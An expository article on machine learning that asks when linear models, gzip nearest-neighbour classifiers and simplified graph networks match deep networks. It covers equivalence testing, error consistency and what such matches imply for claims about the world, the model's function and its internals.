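# When Simple Linear Baselines Match Deep Networks, and What That Means for Interpretability Claims

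## Linear models, deep networks and interpretability claims

A linear model makes a prediction by multiplying each input by a fixed weight and adding up the results. A deep network does much the same in a series of layers, with a nonlinear step between them. The nonlinear steps let it represent patterns that no single weighted sum can, and researchers usually choose a deep network because they expect those patterns to matter. On a fair number of published tasks, however, a linear model scores about as well. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from long-term forecasting, where one-layer linear models outperformed a group of Transformers (the type of network behind today's chatbots) across nine datasets.

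Results like this matter for interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained models do and how. Suppose a researcher reports that a network has learned to predict which hospital patients will die by using a subtle interaction among dozens of measurements. If a weighted sum of the same measurements predicts deaths equally well, the researcher may still be right, but the network's good predictions are no longer evidence for the claim.

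### Linear models and logistic regression

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, take the task of deciding whether a film review is positive. They turn each review into six numbers, its features: how many positive words it contains, how many negative words, whether "no" appears, how many first- and second-person pronouns there are, whether there is an exclamation mark, and the logarithm of the review's length. For n features x₁ to xₙ, a linear model's score is

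z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where each w is a weight and b, the bias, is a constant. In their example the weights are 2.5, −5.0, −1.2, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.7, and the bias is 0.1. A review with feature values 3, 2, 1, 3, 0 and 4.19 then gets a score of 0.833.

A score can be any number, so it is not yet a probability. Logistic regression squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

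P(positive) = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability for this review is 0.70. The model classifies a review as positive when the probability is above 0.5, that is, when z is above 0. The points where z equals 0 form a straight line with two features, a plane with three, and a higher-dimensional equivalent with more. Logistic regression counts as a linear model because this boundary is flat, even though the sigmoid makes the probability a curved function of z.

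*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses "linear" to mean linear relative to a fixed set of features, so changing the features changes what counts as linear. The film-review model is linear in the logarithm of length but not in length itself. Jurafsky and Martin also describe features that combine conditions, such as one that equals 1 only when a word is "St." and the word before it has a capital letter. Writing such a feature by hand adds nonlinearity before the linear model is applied.

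A good linear fit also doesn't show that the underlying relationship is linear. Lin and colleagues explain that every task has a best linear rule, the one with the smallest average squared error, however curved the true relationship is. That rule may even be quite accurate.

### Deep networks and why they need nonlinearities

A deep network consists of small units, each of which computes a weighted sum plus a bias and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Units side by side form a layer. With x standing for the whole list of inputs, a network with one hidden layer computes

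h = g(W₁x + b₁)
z = W₂h + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases, g is the nonlinearity, and h is the list of the layer's activations. Deeper networks repeat the first line, each time using the previous layer's activations as input.

Everything depends on g. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, show what happens without it:

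z = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂
 = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The product W₂W₁ is a single table of weights, and W₂b₁ + b₂ is a single list of constants, so the two layers are equivalent to one. Repeating this step reduces any number of such layers to one. Researchers can therefore delete the nonlinearities from a deep network and retrain it as a linear model. Any drop in score is a rough measure of what the nonlinearities contributed.

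Jurafsky and Martin note that the final layer of an ordinary deep classifier is a logistic regression on features the network has learned, rather than features a person designed. Comparing a linear model with a deep network therefore largely means comparing the features they use.

### A worked example with AND and XOR

Two binary inputs are enough to show what a linear model cannot do. AND is 1 when both inputs are 1, OR is 1 when at least one is, and XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one is.

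| x₁ | x₂ | AND | XOR | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A linear model that outputs 1 when its score is above 0 can compute AND with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1, since x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive only when both inputs are 1. If the four possible inputs are plotted as the corners of a square, a straight line separates (1,1) from the other three.

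No line can separate the 1s of XOR from its 0s, because the 1s sit at opposite corners of the square. Minsky and Papert proved this in 1969. A linear model outputs 1 when its score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, is above 0. The score at (0,0) must not be above 0, so b ≤ 0. The scores at (1,0) and (0,1) must be above 0, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and therefore w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. But w₁ + w₂ + b is the score at (1,1), so the model outputs 1 there, while the XOR of 1 and 1 is 0.

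A line can correctly classify at most three of the four XOR points. For example, weights of 1 and 1 with a bias of 0 compute OR, which differs from XOR only at (1,1).

A hidden layer of two units fixes this mistake. In the solution that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output is h₁ − 2h₂. The unit h₂ is 0 for three of the inputs and 1 at (1,1), where it lowers the output from 2 to the correct value of 0. A linear model could also compute XOR if someone added the product x₁x₂ as a third feature, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals XOR exactly.

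The linear model's accuracy also depends on how often each input occurs. The OR rule gets three of the four inputs right, so it scores 75% if all four are equally common and 99% if (1,1) makes up only one case in a hundred. If (1,1) never occurs, the OR rule and the XOR network both score 100%, although they compute different functions.

### Test sets, accuracy, AUC and baselines

Researchers fit a model's weights on one set of labelled examples, the training set, and report its score on a test set not used for fitting. This separation guards against overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in the training examples that do not recur. But Lin and colleagues point out that if the test cases are a random sample from the same hospital as the training cases, a good score does not show whether the model will work at another hospital or in a later year.

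The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test cases that the model gets right. A useless model can still have high accuracy. Jurafsky and Martin (2025 draft) imagine a pie company searching a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A classifier that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of them. Rules that ignore the input, like this one, are called trivial predictors.

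AUC, short for "area under the curve", is harder to inflate in this way. The curve plots the share of positive cases that a model catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for answering "positive" changes. Google's online lesson *Classification* gives a more useful definition of AUC as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking gets 1.0 and random guessing gets 0.5. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* credits Hanley and McNeil (1982) with showing that AUC is equivalent to the Wilcoxon statistic, an older test that compares two groups by the ranks of their members. Because only the order of the scores matters, passing them through a sigmoid leaves AUC unchanged. The "not about pie" classifier gives every tweet the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 when ties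 count as half.

Accuracy and AUC can differ widely on XOR. When the four inputs are equally common, the OR rule has an accuracy of 75%, but its AUC is 0.5, as is the AUC of every other linear model. There are four ways to pair a positive input with a negative one, and the differences in score are w₁, −w₁, w₂ and −w₂, so each pair in the right order is matched by another in the wrong order. *6 deep feedforward networks*, a set of study notes, gives the linear function that minimizes squared error on XOR as one with zero weights and a constant output of ½. Whether a linear model "nearly" solves XOR therefore depends on the metric as well as the mix of cases.

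A score is hard to interpret without comparisons, and Ellington and colleagues list the ones that a new deep learning method needs. Ablations remove parts of the method to check that each one helps. State-of-the-art comparisons compare the method with existing models of similar complexity. A method could pass both and still be far more elaborate than its task requires. Researchers can check for this by comparing it with a simple baseline, which is a deliberately simple model fitted to the same task.

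Claude Opus 5, a language model, wrote simple baselines for 36 tasks from deep learning studies in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*-family journals. On 12 of the 36, the typical baseline equalled or beat the published network. However, the baselines were simple only in a broad sense. The model's instructions were to write a reasonable model, without pretrained weights, that could run on an ordinary processor within 30 minutes. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and are not linear, and 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The 12 matches therefore show that a model requiring less computation would have been enough, but not that a linear model would have been.

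### Three kinds of interpretability claim

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas and that anyone making a claim about it should define the term. Lipton's example of a model trained to predict death from pneumonia shows why. The model gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively.

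Three different claims could come out of that finding:

- Asthma protects people against dying of pneumonia. This is a claim about the world, and the data do not support it.
- The model lowers its predicted risk when a patient has asthma. This is a claim about the function the model computes from inputs to outputs, and it is true.
- Some part of the model represents asthma. This is a claim about internals, and the predictions alone don't establish it.

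People easily confuse these three claims. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) argues that current methods conflate two goals, auditing a model and learning about the phenomenon it predicts. A simple model that matches the network raises a different problem for each claim.

Claims about the world usually rest on the argument that the network predicts well, so whatever it relies on must be important in nature. If a linear model predicts equally well, this argument fails for any supposed discovery that goes beyond a weighted sum, because good prediction evidently did not require it. But the match does not show that nature is simple. Lin and colleagues analyze a case in which the researcher sees only a noisy measurement of the true cause, and the two are normally distributed with correlation r. The noise multiplies the linear part of the relationship with the outcome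 by r, and a component of degree k by r to the power k. At a correlation of 0.5, the linear part halves and a cubic part falls to an eighth. A linear model could therefore come close to the best achievable score on such data even though the underlying mechanism is strongly nonlinear.

**Claims about the function.** If a linear model scores as well as a deep network, the network may be computing something close to a weighted sum. In that case, an explanation full of interactions describes parts of the network that hardly affect its output. But equal scores don't guarantee similar outputs. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on 20% of cases if they never make the same mistake. To find out whether the network is close to linear, researchers have to compare outputs, for example by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the network.

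**Claims about internals** have the least to do with test scores. In the XOR network, the unit h₂ has a definite function even if the test data never include (1,1), so a perfect match by the OR rule on those data would not refute a correct description of h₂. But the evidence for such descriptions can mislead. Researchers often gather it with probes, small models trained to read a property from activations, or with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. If a probe reads the property equally well from a network with random weights, its success does not show that training put the property there. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that without a precise target, even well-designed metrics can validate structure no different from a random baseline. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes information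 that a network's activations encode from information that the network causally uses. Showing causal use requires intervening on the network and observing a change in its behaviour, and the book finds such evidence scarce for claims about machine cognition.

A linear model that matches a deep network is not necessarily easy to interpret. Lipton observes that a linear model with thousands of inputs, or with heavily engineered ones, may be harder to understand than a compact network. Its weights can also change with the choice of features. In one of Lipton's examples, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

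### The questions at issue

How often do simple models match deep ones across ordinary tasks, as well as the well-known cases where deep networks did no better? When they do, is the task itself simple, or is the benchmark (the fixed dataset and metric used to represent the task) unable to distinguish better models from worse ones? And should interpretability researchers test a simple explanation before building an elaborate one? *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives some reason to think they should. It rates four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds that none currently meets all three standards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, leaves more room for elaborate methods. It asks when studying a network's mechanisms is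 necessary and when something simpler would suffice.

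## What counts as simple and what counts as a match

The claim that a simple model matches a deep network is informative only once "simple" and "match" are defined. A model can be simple in at least four ways, and it can be simple in one way but complicated in another.

### Four axes of simplicity

One measure of simplicity is the class of functions a model can represent. By this measure, a weighted sum is simpler than a decision tree or a multilayer network, because the effect of one feature cannot depend on the value of another.

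The features that a model is linear in also matter. They may be raw inputs such as pixel values, hand-designed quantities, random transformations of the inputs, or the activations of a trained network. For example, simple graph convolution, a graph network without its nonlinear steps, is linear in averages over neighbouring nodes.

People often measure simplicity by the number of fitted parameters. A logistic regression that predicts where aftershocks will occur has two. *“Low-Resource” Text Classification* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists about 260,000 for a logistic regression on the words of news articles, and 109 million for BERT, an early Transformer. But it also lists zero for a method that runs each text through a pretrained network and looks up the most similar training texts, because nobody fitted the network's parameters to this task.

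The last axis is the knowledge that goes into the features. *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* (Opitz, 2023) trained the same type of linear classifier on three versions of the same word features. On 20 Newsgroups, a set of online discussion posts, raw word counts gave 78.6% accuracy, and recording only whether each word was present gave 79.9%. A weighting called TF-IDF, which discounts words that occur in many documents, gave 85.3%. The function class and the number of parameters stayed the same, so the gain of almost seven points over raw counts came from the knowledge built into TF-IDF that common words reveal little about a text's topic.

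### When "a linear model suffices"

Five models that researchers might reasonably call simple come out very differently on these axes:

| Model | Class of function | Features | Parameters fitted to the task | Knowledge in the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | Weighted sum | Designed by a person | One per word and class | Some, from the designer |
| Logistic regression on a frozen deep network | Weighted sum | Learned by the network | One per activation and class | Whatever the network learned |
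| Linear model on random features | Weighted sum | Random nonlinear transformations | One per random feature | None about the task |
| Boosted trees | Sum of many small decision trees | Raw or designed | Often thousands | Varies |
| Nearest neighbours with compression distance | Vote among stored examples | Compressed file sizes | None | Similar texts share strings |

Only the word-count model supports the sentence "a linear model suffices" in its ordinary sense, and the sentence should still name the features.

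Logistic regression on a frozen network's activations supports a much narrower claim. With 1,000 activations, a yes-or-no classifier fits only 1,001 numbers, but every activation depends on the network's weights. A good score shows that the network has already done the nonlinear work, but not that the task could be done without it.

Random features are an unusual case because the hidden layer is nonlinear but untrained. For example, no linear model can compute XOR from x₁ and x₂ alone. Suppose we add one ReLU unit with arbitrary weights of 0.7 and 0.4 and a bias of −0.5. Its output, u, is 0 at (0,0) and (0,1), 0.2 at (1,0), and 0.6 at (1,1), so the weighted sum 2x₁ + x₂ − 5u equals XOR exactly. If a linear model on random features matches a deep network, then the task did not require trained hidden layers, but it may still be strongly nonlinear in its inputs.

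Boosted trees handle interactions easily, since a tree that splits on x₁ and then on x₂ can compute XOR. Ellington and colleagues cite a benchmark of 45 tabular datasets on which tree-based methods beat the neural networks tested, at least for medium-sized data. When boosted trees match a deep network, the task does not require one. The match is not evidence against a claim that the network relies on interactions between features, since the trees may rely on the same interactions.

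The compression method comes from Jiang and colleagues. Two similar texts share words and phrases, so a program such as gzip, a common file compressor, can store them together in little more space than one of them alone. The method compresses each text separately, then compresses the two joined together, and computes their distance from the three compressed sizes:

distance = (joined size − smaller size) / larger size

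If two articles compress to 300 and 400 bytes, and to 450 when joined, their distance is (450 − 300)/400, or 0.375. If the joined text compresses to 650 bytes, the distance is 0.875. The method gives a new text the most common label among the k training texts closest to it. It fits no parameters, and its core is 14 lines of Python. It must also store every training text, and computing the distances for a dataset of 1.4 million questions took six days. The method is simple to describe, but its rule is not a weighted sum, so its success would not show whether a linear model suffices.

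### Margins and equivalence tests

Two models match when their scores differ by no more than a stated margin, on a stated metric and test set. Researchers often conclude that models perform equally well just because a test found no statistically significant difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) counts this among the most widespread misinterpretations in science. A non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the data were too few or too variable to reveal one.

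An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin δ, starts from the assumption that the true difference Δ is at least that large, and tries to reject it:

H₀: |Δ| ≥ δ
H₁: |Δ| < δ

The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one against Δ ≤ −δ and the other against Δ ≥ δ, and both must reject their null hypotheses. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives an equivalent rule for the 5% level, which is that the models match if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

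Suppose the margin is two points of accuracy and there are 500 test cases. The network alone is right on 30 of them and the linear model alone is right on 25, so the network is ahead by one point. The 90% interval for its lead runs from about −1.4 to 3.4 points. The lead isn't significant, but the models don't count as a match either, because the network could plausibly be three points better. With 5,000 cases and the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 0.2 and 1.8 points. The models now count as a match because the whole interval is within the two-point margin, even though the network is significantly better by the ordinary test at the 5% level.

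A network's score depends on the choice of test cases, and it also changes when the network is retrained from a different random start. *Equivalence testing and run-count design* therefore treats the AUC of each training run as one observation.

Whether two methods match depends on the margin, the largest difference that still counts as a match, which the researcher should fix before the experiment. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing it on the smallest effect of interest. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares linear probes with small nonlinear ones across ten models, sets its margin empirically. The margin is 0.03 on a correlation score, twice a tolerance the paper had measured for differences between layers. With only ten models this test is demanding, because even an average difference of exactly zero would fail if the differences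 had a standard deviation above about 0.052.

For interpretability, the margin for a match should be smaller than the amount the claimed structure could add to the score. Suppose the task is XOR and only 1% of the inputs are (1,1). The linear OR rule is wrong only on those inputs, so it scores 99%, and a margin of two points would count it as a match for a perfect network even though it misses the interaction entirely.

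### Tuning, leakage and the noise ceiling

Scores also depend on how much effort went into each model. Jiang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 54.9% on Ohsumed, a set of medical abstracts, for logistic regression with TF-IDF features. Opitz got 68.1% from a different linear classifier with its default settings. Network scores vary as much. Jiang and colleagues got 86.8% on 20 Newsgroups with BERT, but they list an earlier paper that reported 67.9%. So a margin of two points means little unless researchers tried a similar number of settings for both models and chose among them using the same validation data.

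Developers of a new network usually have more reason to tune it than to tune its rivals, which biases comparisons against simple baselines. Comparisons can also be biased in favor of the baselines. Ellington and colleagues compared their baselines with published scores and did not retrain the deep networks under the same budget, so some of the networks they matched may have had room to improve.

Data leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches a model during training. In the simplest form, a test case also appears in the training set. Ellington and colleagues excluded pretrained weights from their baselines because public pretraining data may include the test cases. Leakage helps most when a model can memorize, and a nearest-neighbour method memorizes by design. With leakage, the training text nearest to a test text is often a copy of it.

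The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given the errors and randomness in the labels. If a random 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, a model that always predicts the true answer will score 90%. A linear model at 88% and a network at 89% are then both close to the ceiling, and a more elaborate model could score only slightly higher. If the ceiling were 99%, the same two scores would show that both models were missing patterns in the data, though not necessarily the same ones.

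Researchers sometimes create label noise themselves. Some texts in a Filipino dataset about dengue fever had more than one label, and Jiang and colleagues kept one at random for each text. When a text had two labels, no model can predict the label they kept more than half the time, unless it was trained on the answer.

Whether two models match also depends on the metric. AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so a model that gives probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 can have the same AUC as one that gives 0.99 and 0.01. A doctor who needed to know a patient's actual risk would find the two models very different.

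### The gzip classifier

Jiang and colleagues reported that their compression method beat BERT on all five datasets they had chosen to be unlike BERT's training text. Three were news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili, one was Chinese news in Latin letters (Sogou), and one was the Filipino dengue texts. The method came close to BERT on AG News, a standard set of English news items, scoring 93.7% to BERT's 94.4%, but fell well short on 20 Newsgroups, with 68.5% to BERT's 86.8%. Still, the idea that a file compressor could beat a Transformer drew a lot of attention, and within days the code had more than 1,500 stars on GitHub.

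Ken Schutte then found a problem in how the code computed accuracy. The method used two neighbours (k = 2), and when their labels differed, the code counted the tie as correct if either label was right. This in effect gave the classifier two guesses to BERT's one. An appendix to the paper does mention reporting the "maximum possible accuracy" for the nearest-neighbour methods, so the rival nearest-neighbour methods had the same advantage, but the trained networks did not.

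Opitz gives a formula for the accuracy under random tie-breaking when k = 2. If O is the accuracy with every tie that includes the right label counted as correct, and P is the accuracy with all of those ties counted as wrong, then

expected accuracy = (O + P) / 2

Schutte's code repository, *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn*, reports an AG News accuracy of 93.7% with the original method and 86.3% with random tie-breaking. These figures imply that both neighbours had the right label for about 79% of the items, and exactly one had it for about 15%. The original method counted both groups as correct.

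Using only the single nearest neighbour avoids ties and raises the AG News score slightly, to 87.6%. The table shows the effect on results for the five datasets where gzip had beaten BERT. The overlap is the share of distinct test texts that also appear in the training set, and the last column gives results for Opitz's linear classifier on TF-IDF features.

| Dataset | gzip, as published | gzip, nearest neighbour only | BERT | Overlap | Linear classifier |
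|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1% | 83.5% | 83.8% | 23.8% | 88.9% |
| Kirundi news | 90.5% | 85.8% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 89.9% |
| Swahili news | 92.7% | 85.0% | 89.7% | 0.5% | 89.9% |
| Sogou news | 97.5% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 0% | – |
| Filipino dengue texts | 99.8% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% |

The Filipino result is not a valid test because the training and test sets were identical, which Opitz attributes to a probable data-loading error. Gzip no longer beats BERT on any of the other four datasets, though it comes within half a point on two. The Kirundi scores are also doubtful for every model because nine in ten of the distinct test texts were in the training set.

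The method can do better with more than one neighbour. Schutte's results for AG News reach 89.8% with 35 neighbours and a fair way of breaking ties, though this is still well short of BERT. The method kept some of its advantage over BERT when training data were very scarce. With five labelled examples per class, Opitz's corrected scores for the single nearest neighbour were 34.0% on Kinyarwanda and 42.6% on Swahili, against 24.0% and 39.6% for BERT. The linear classifier beat both, with 46.1% and 63.9%.

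Opitz also tested whether compression contributed to the method's success by replacing the compression distance with the share of words that two texts have in common. Over seven datasets, excluding the Filipino one, the corrected averages for the single nearest neighbour were 75.4% with gzip and 76.5% with shared words. Anyone attributing gzip's results to a special ability of compressors to detect regularity would need to rule out word overlap as a simpler explanation.

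The linear classifier, which Jiang and colleagues had left out of their comparison on the five unfamiliar datasets, was the better candidate for a match. It averaged 87.8% over the same seven datasets, against 88.1% for BERT, though it led by 5.1 points on Kinyarwanda and trailed by 6.0 on Ohsumed. If the seven datasets count as the observations, the 90% interval for the average difference (linear minus BERT) runs from about −2.8 to 2.2 points. This supports a match on average within three points, but not within two. Even the three-point claim is somewhat generous, because two of the datasets come from the same collection of Reuters articles and so aren't independent observations.

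### Equal accuracy and different answers

Suppose two models pass all of these checks and each gets 90 of the same 100 yes-or-no cases right. They disagree on the cases where exactly one of them is wrong, so if they share m of their 10 errors, they disagree on (10 − m) + (10 − m) = 20 − 2m cases. This ranges from 20 cases if they share no errors to none if they share all 10.

Raw agreement is hard to judge, because two accurate models will agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure that they call error consistency. For models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

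c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is the observed agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases that both models get right or both get wrong. For two models that are each 90% accurate, c_exp is 0.82.

| Shared errors in 100 cases | Cases of disagreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −0.11 |
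| 1 | 18 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ for two equally accurate models as the proportion of cases on which one would have to copy the other's success or failure to produce the observed agreement, if it succeeded and failed independently on the rest.

Geirhos and colleagues used the measure on image classifiers. One was CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections. Its developers had described it as the best current model of part of the primate visual system. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, its average consistency with human observers was only 0.066. ResNet-50, an ordinary network without feedback, scored 0.068, and pairs of humans averaged 0.331. The consistency between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711, which means the two networks succeeded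 and failed on largely the same images despite their different designs.

Geirhos and colleagues used pairs of humans as a reference point, and a comparison between a linear model and a deep network needs one too. A natural choice is the consistency between two training runs of the same network. If the linear model agrees with the network about as well as a retrained copy does, a more elaborate account has little left to explain in the network's pattern of errors.

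Error consistency (κ) is reliable only when the two models' accuracies are close. A model with 95% accuracy and one with 85% cannot have a κ above 0.46, even if the weaker model is wrong on every case the better model gets wrong. Error consistency is also noisy, and Klein and colleagues found that its 95% interval still spans about 0.2 with 400 test cases. With more than two classes, κ counts two models as agreeing when both get a case wrong, even if their answers differ.

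A high κ also does not show that two models use the same strategy, although models that use the same strategy must share errors. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always produce the same result.

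## Graph networks with the nonlinear steps removed

In *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) removed the nonlinear steps from a popular graph network and retrained what was left. The result was a logistic regression that scored about as well as the original network on several standard datasets.

### Node classification and the GCN layer

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. In Cora, a standard dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are citation links. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words it contains, and belongs to one of seven subject areas. Node classification here means predicting the subject of every paper from a few labelled ones. In the usual version, a model trains on 140 labelled papers, 20 per subject, but also uses the words and citations of all the others, including the test papers.

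An ordinary deep network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), would classify each paper from its own words and ignore the citations. The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling introduced in 2017, also uses the edges. Each layer works in three steps:

1. Average each node's features with those of its neighbours.
2. Multiply the result by a table of learned weights.
3. Apply a ReLU to every number in the result.

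The averaging has no learned parameters. If node i has dᵢ neighbours, its own features get a weight of 1/(dᵢ + 1), and those of neighbour j get a weight of 1/√((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)). The extra 1s come from self-loops, which make every node a neighbour of itself. The weights don't always add up to 1, so this is an average only in a loose sense. With S for the table of these weights, X for the features of all the nodes, and Θ₁ for the learned weights, the first layer computes

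H₁ = ReLU(S X Θ₁)

The next layer does the same to H₁. The last layer uses a softmax instead of the ReLU. Softmax extends the sigmoid to more than two classes and turns a node's scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

### Deleting the ReLUs

Wu and colleagues suspected that most of the GCN's benefit came from the averaging. Without its ReLU, a two-layer GCN computes

softmax(S (S X Θ₁) Θ₂) = softmax(S² X Θ)

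where Θ = Θ₁Θ₂. The two weight tables collapse into one, as they do in any network without nonlinearities. The averaging steps multiply X from the left and the weights multiply it from the right, so they can be grouped separately. With K layers the result is

softmax(S^K X Θ)

Wu and colleagues named this model simple graph convolution (SGC). S^K X has no learned parameters, so a researcher can compute it once before training. The remaining step is to fit a logistic regression to the smoothed features.

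A path of three nodes, A–B–C, shows what the smoothing does. With self-loops, S is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| C | 0 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Suppose a feature is 1 at A and 0 at B and C. One round of smoothing turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.50, 0.41, 0), and a second round gives (0.42, 0.34, 0.17). C now has a nonzero value even though it has no edge to A, because part of A's value has passed through B.

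### Smoothing as a low-pass filter

Any set of values on a graph is a sum of basic patterns, much as a sound is a sum of low and high tones. Each pattern has a frequency λ, which is low if the values change little along edges and high if they change sharply. (The patterns are the eigenvectors of I − S, where I is the identity matrix, and the frequencies are its eigenvalues.) One round of smoothing multiplies a pattern by 1 − λ, so K rounds multiply it by (1 − λ)^K. The three-node path has three patterns:

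| Pattern | λ | Share left after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All three nodes have the same sign | 0 | 1 |
| A and C have opposite signs, and B is 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B has the opposite sign to A and C | 7/6 | 1/36 |

SGC is therefore a low-pass filter followed by a linear classifier. It keeps what neighbours have in common and removes most of what distinguishes them. Without self-loops, the alternating pattern on this path would have a λ of 2, and two rounds would leave it at full strength, since (1 − 2)² = 1. On Cora, self-loops lower the largest λ from 2 to about 1.5.

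Too much smoothing destroys information. As K grows, (1, 0, 0) approaches (0.29, 0.35, 0.29), and A and C become indistinguishable.

### Where SGC matched

The main comparison used three citation graphs, each with 1,000 test papers. The table gives accuracies from Wu and colleagues' own runs, including for the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Dataset | Training labels | SGC | GCN | GAT |
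|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 140 | 81.0% | 81.4% | 83.3% |
| Citeseer | 120 | 71.9% | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| Pubmed | 60 | 78.9% | 79.0% | 78.5% |

SGC is within one point of GCN on all three datasets, though GAT is 2.3 points ahead on Cora. The choice of test papers alone gives each SGC score a standard error of 1.2 to 1.4 points. SGC's scores hardly varied over ten training runs because logistic regression finds nearly the same solution each time, so that variation doesn't measure the error from the choice of test papers. A more flexible model may also have had too little labelled data to show an advantage, since on Cora SGC fits 10,031 weights to 140 labelled papers.

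Labels were plentiful on Reddit, a graph of 233,000 posts in which the task is to predict each post's community. With 152,000 training labels, SGC reached an F1 score of 94.9 (equal to accuracy here, because each post has one label). The best network scored 96.4, so SGC made about 40% more errors. GCN ran out of memory, so there is no direct comparison with it, but two approximations of it scored 93.0 and 93.7. A graph encoder with random weights, followed by logistic regression, scored 93.3. Training the encoder without labels raised this only to 94.0, so learned graph features added little.

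SGC did equally well when Wu and colleagues substituted it for GCNs in other applications. For text classification, they used a graph whose nodes are documents and words. SGC scored between 0.4 points below and 0.6 points above the GCN on five datasets, and on 20 Newsgroups it trained in 19 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for the GCN. The graph may not have mattered much on one of these datasets, the Ohsumed medical abstracts. SGC got 68.5% there, while Opitz's linear classifier got 68.1% from TF-IDF features and no graph, though the two studies may have prepared the data differently. SGC was also about half a point ahead of the GCN on all three datasets for locating social media users.

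On relation extraction, the task of identifying how two things named in a sentence are related, the SGC version scored 67.0% and the GCN version 66.4%. But only the graph component of the SGC version was linear, and the model still contained a recurrent network and an MLP. The result shows that removing the ReLUs between the graph steps did not lower the score, but it does not show that a linear model could do the task.

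### Where SGC failed

Some tasks require one label for a whole graph, such as a molecule, rather than a label for each node. On two such datasets, NCI1 and COLLAB, a network with SGC inside it scored 71.0% and 76.2%. These scores were on par with those of the GCN version but far below those of the graph isomorphism network (GIN).

GCN did no better than SGC here, so the ReLU between averaging steps probably does not explain GIN's lead. GIN sums the features of a node's neighbours, whereas GCN averages them, which loses counts. An atom with two carbon neighbours and an atom with three have the same average but different sums. On the citation graphs, SGC did better than GIN, with 81.0% against 77.6% on Cora, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting by GIN.

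SGC also did badly on QM8, a dataset of quantum-chemical properties of small molecules. Its mean absolute error was 0.03, while two networks with more elaborate graph filters had errors of 0.01. Rounding makes the ratio approximate, but the gap is large compared with those on the citation graphs. A researcher who knew only the node-classification results would have overestimated how well the simplification works on other tasks.

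### Homophily and heterophily

Papers tend to cite papers on the same subject. This tendency of linked nodes to share a label is called homophily, and it is often measured as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. A graph is heterophilous when linked nodes usually have different labels. In the Roman-Empire dataset, for example, the nodes are words in a Wikipedia article, the labels are their grammatical roles, and only 5% of edges join two words with the same role.

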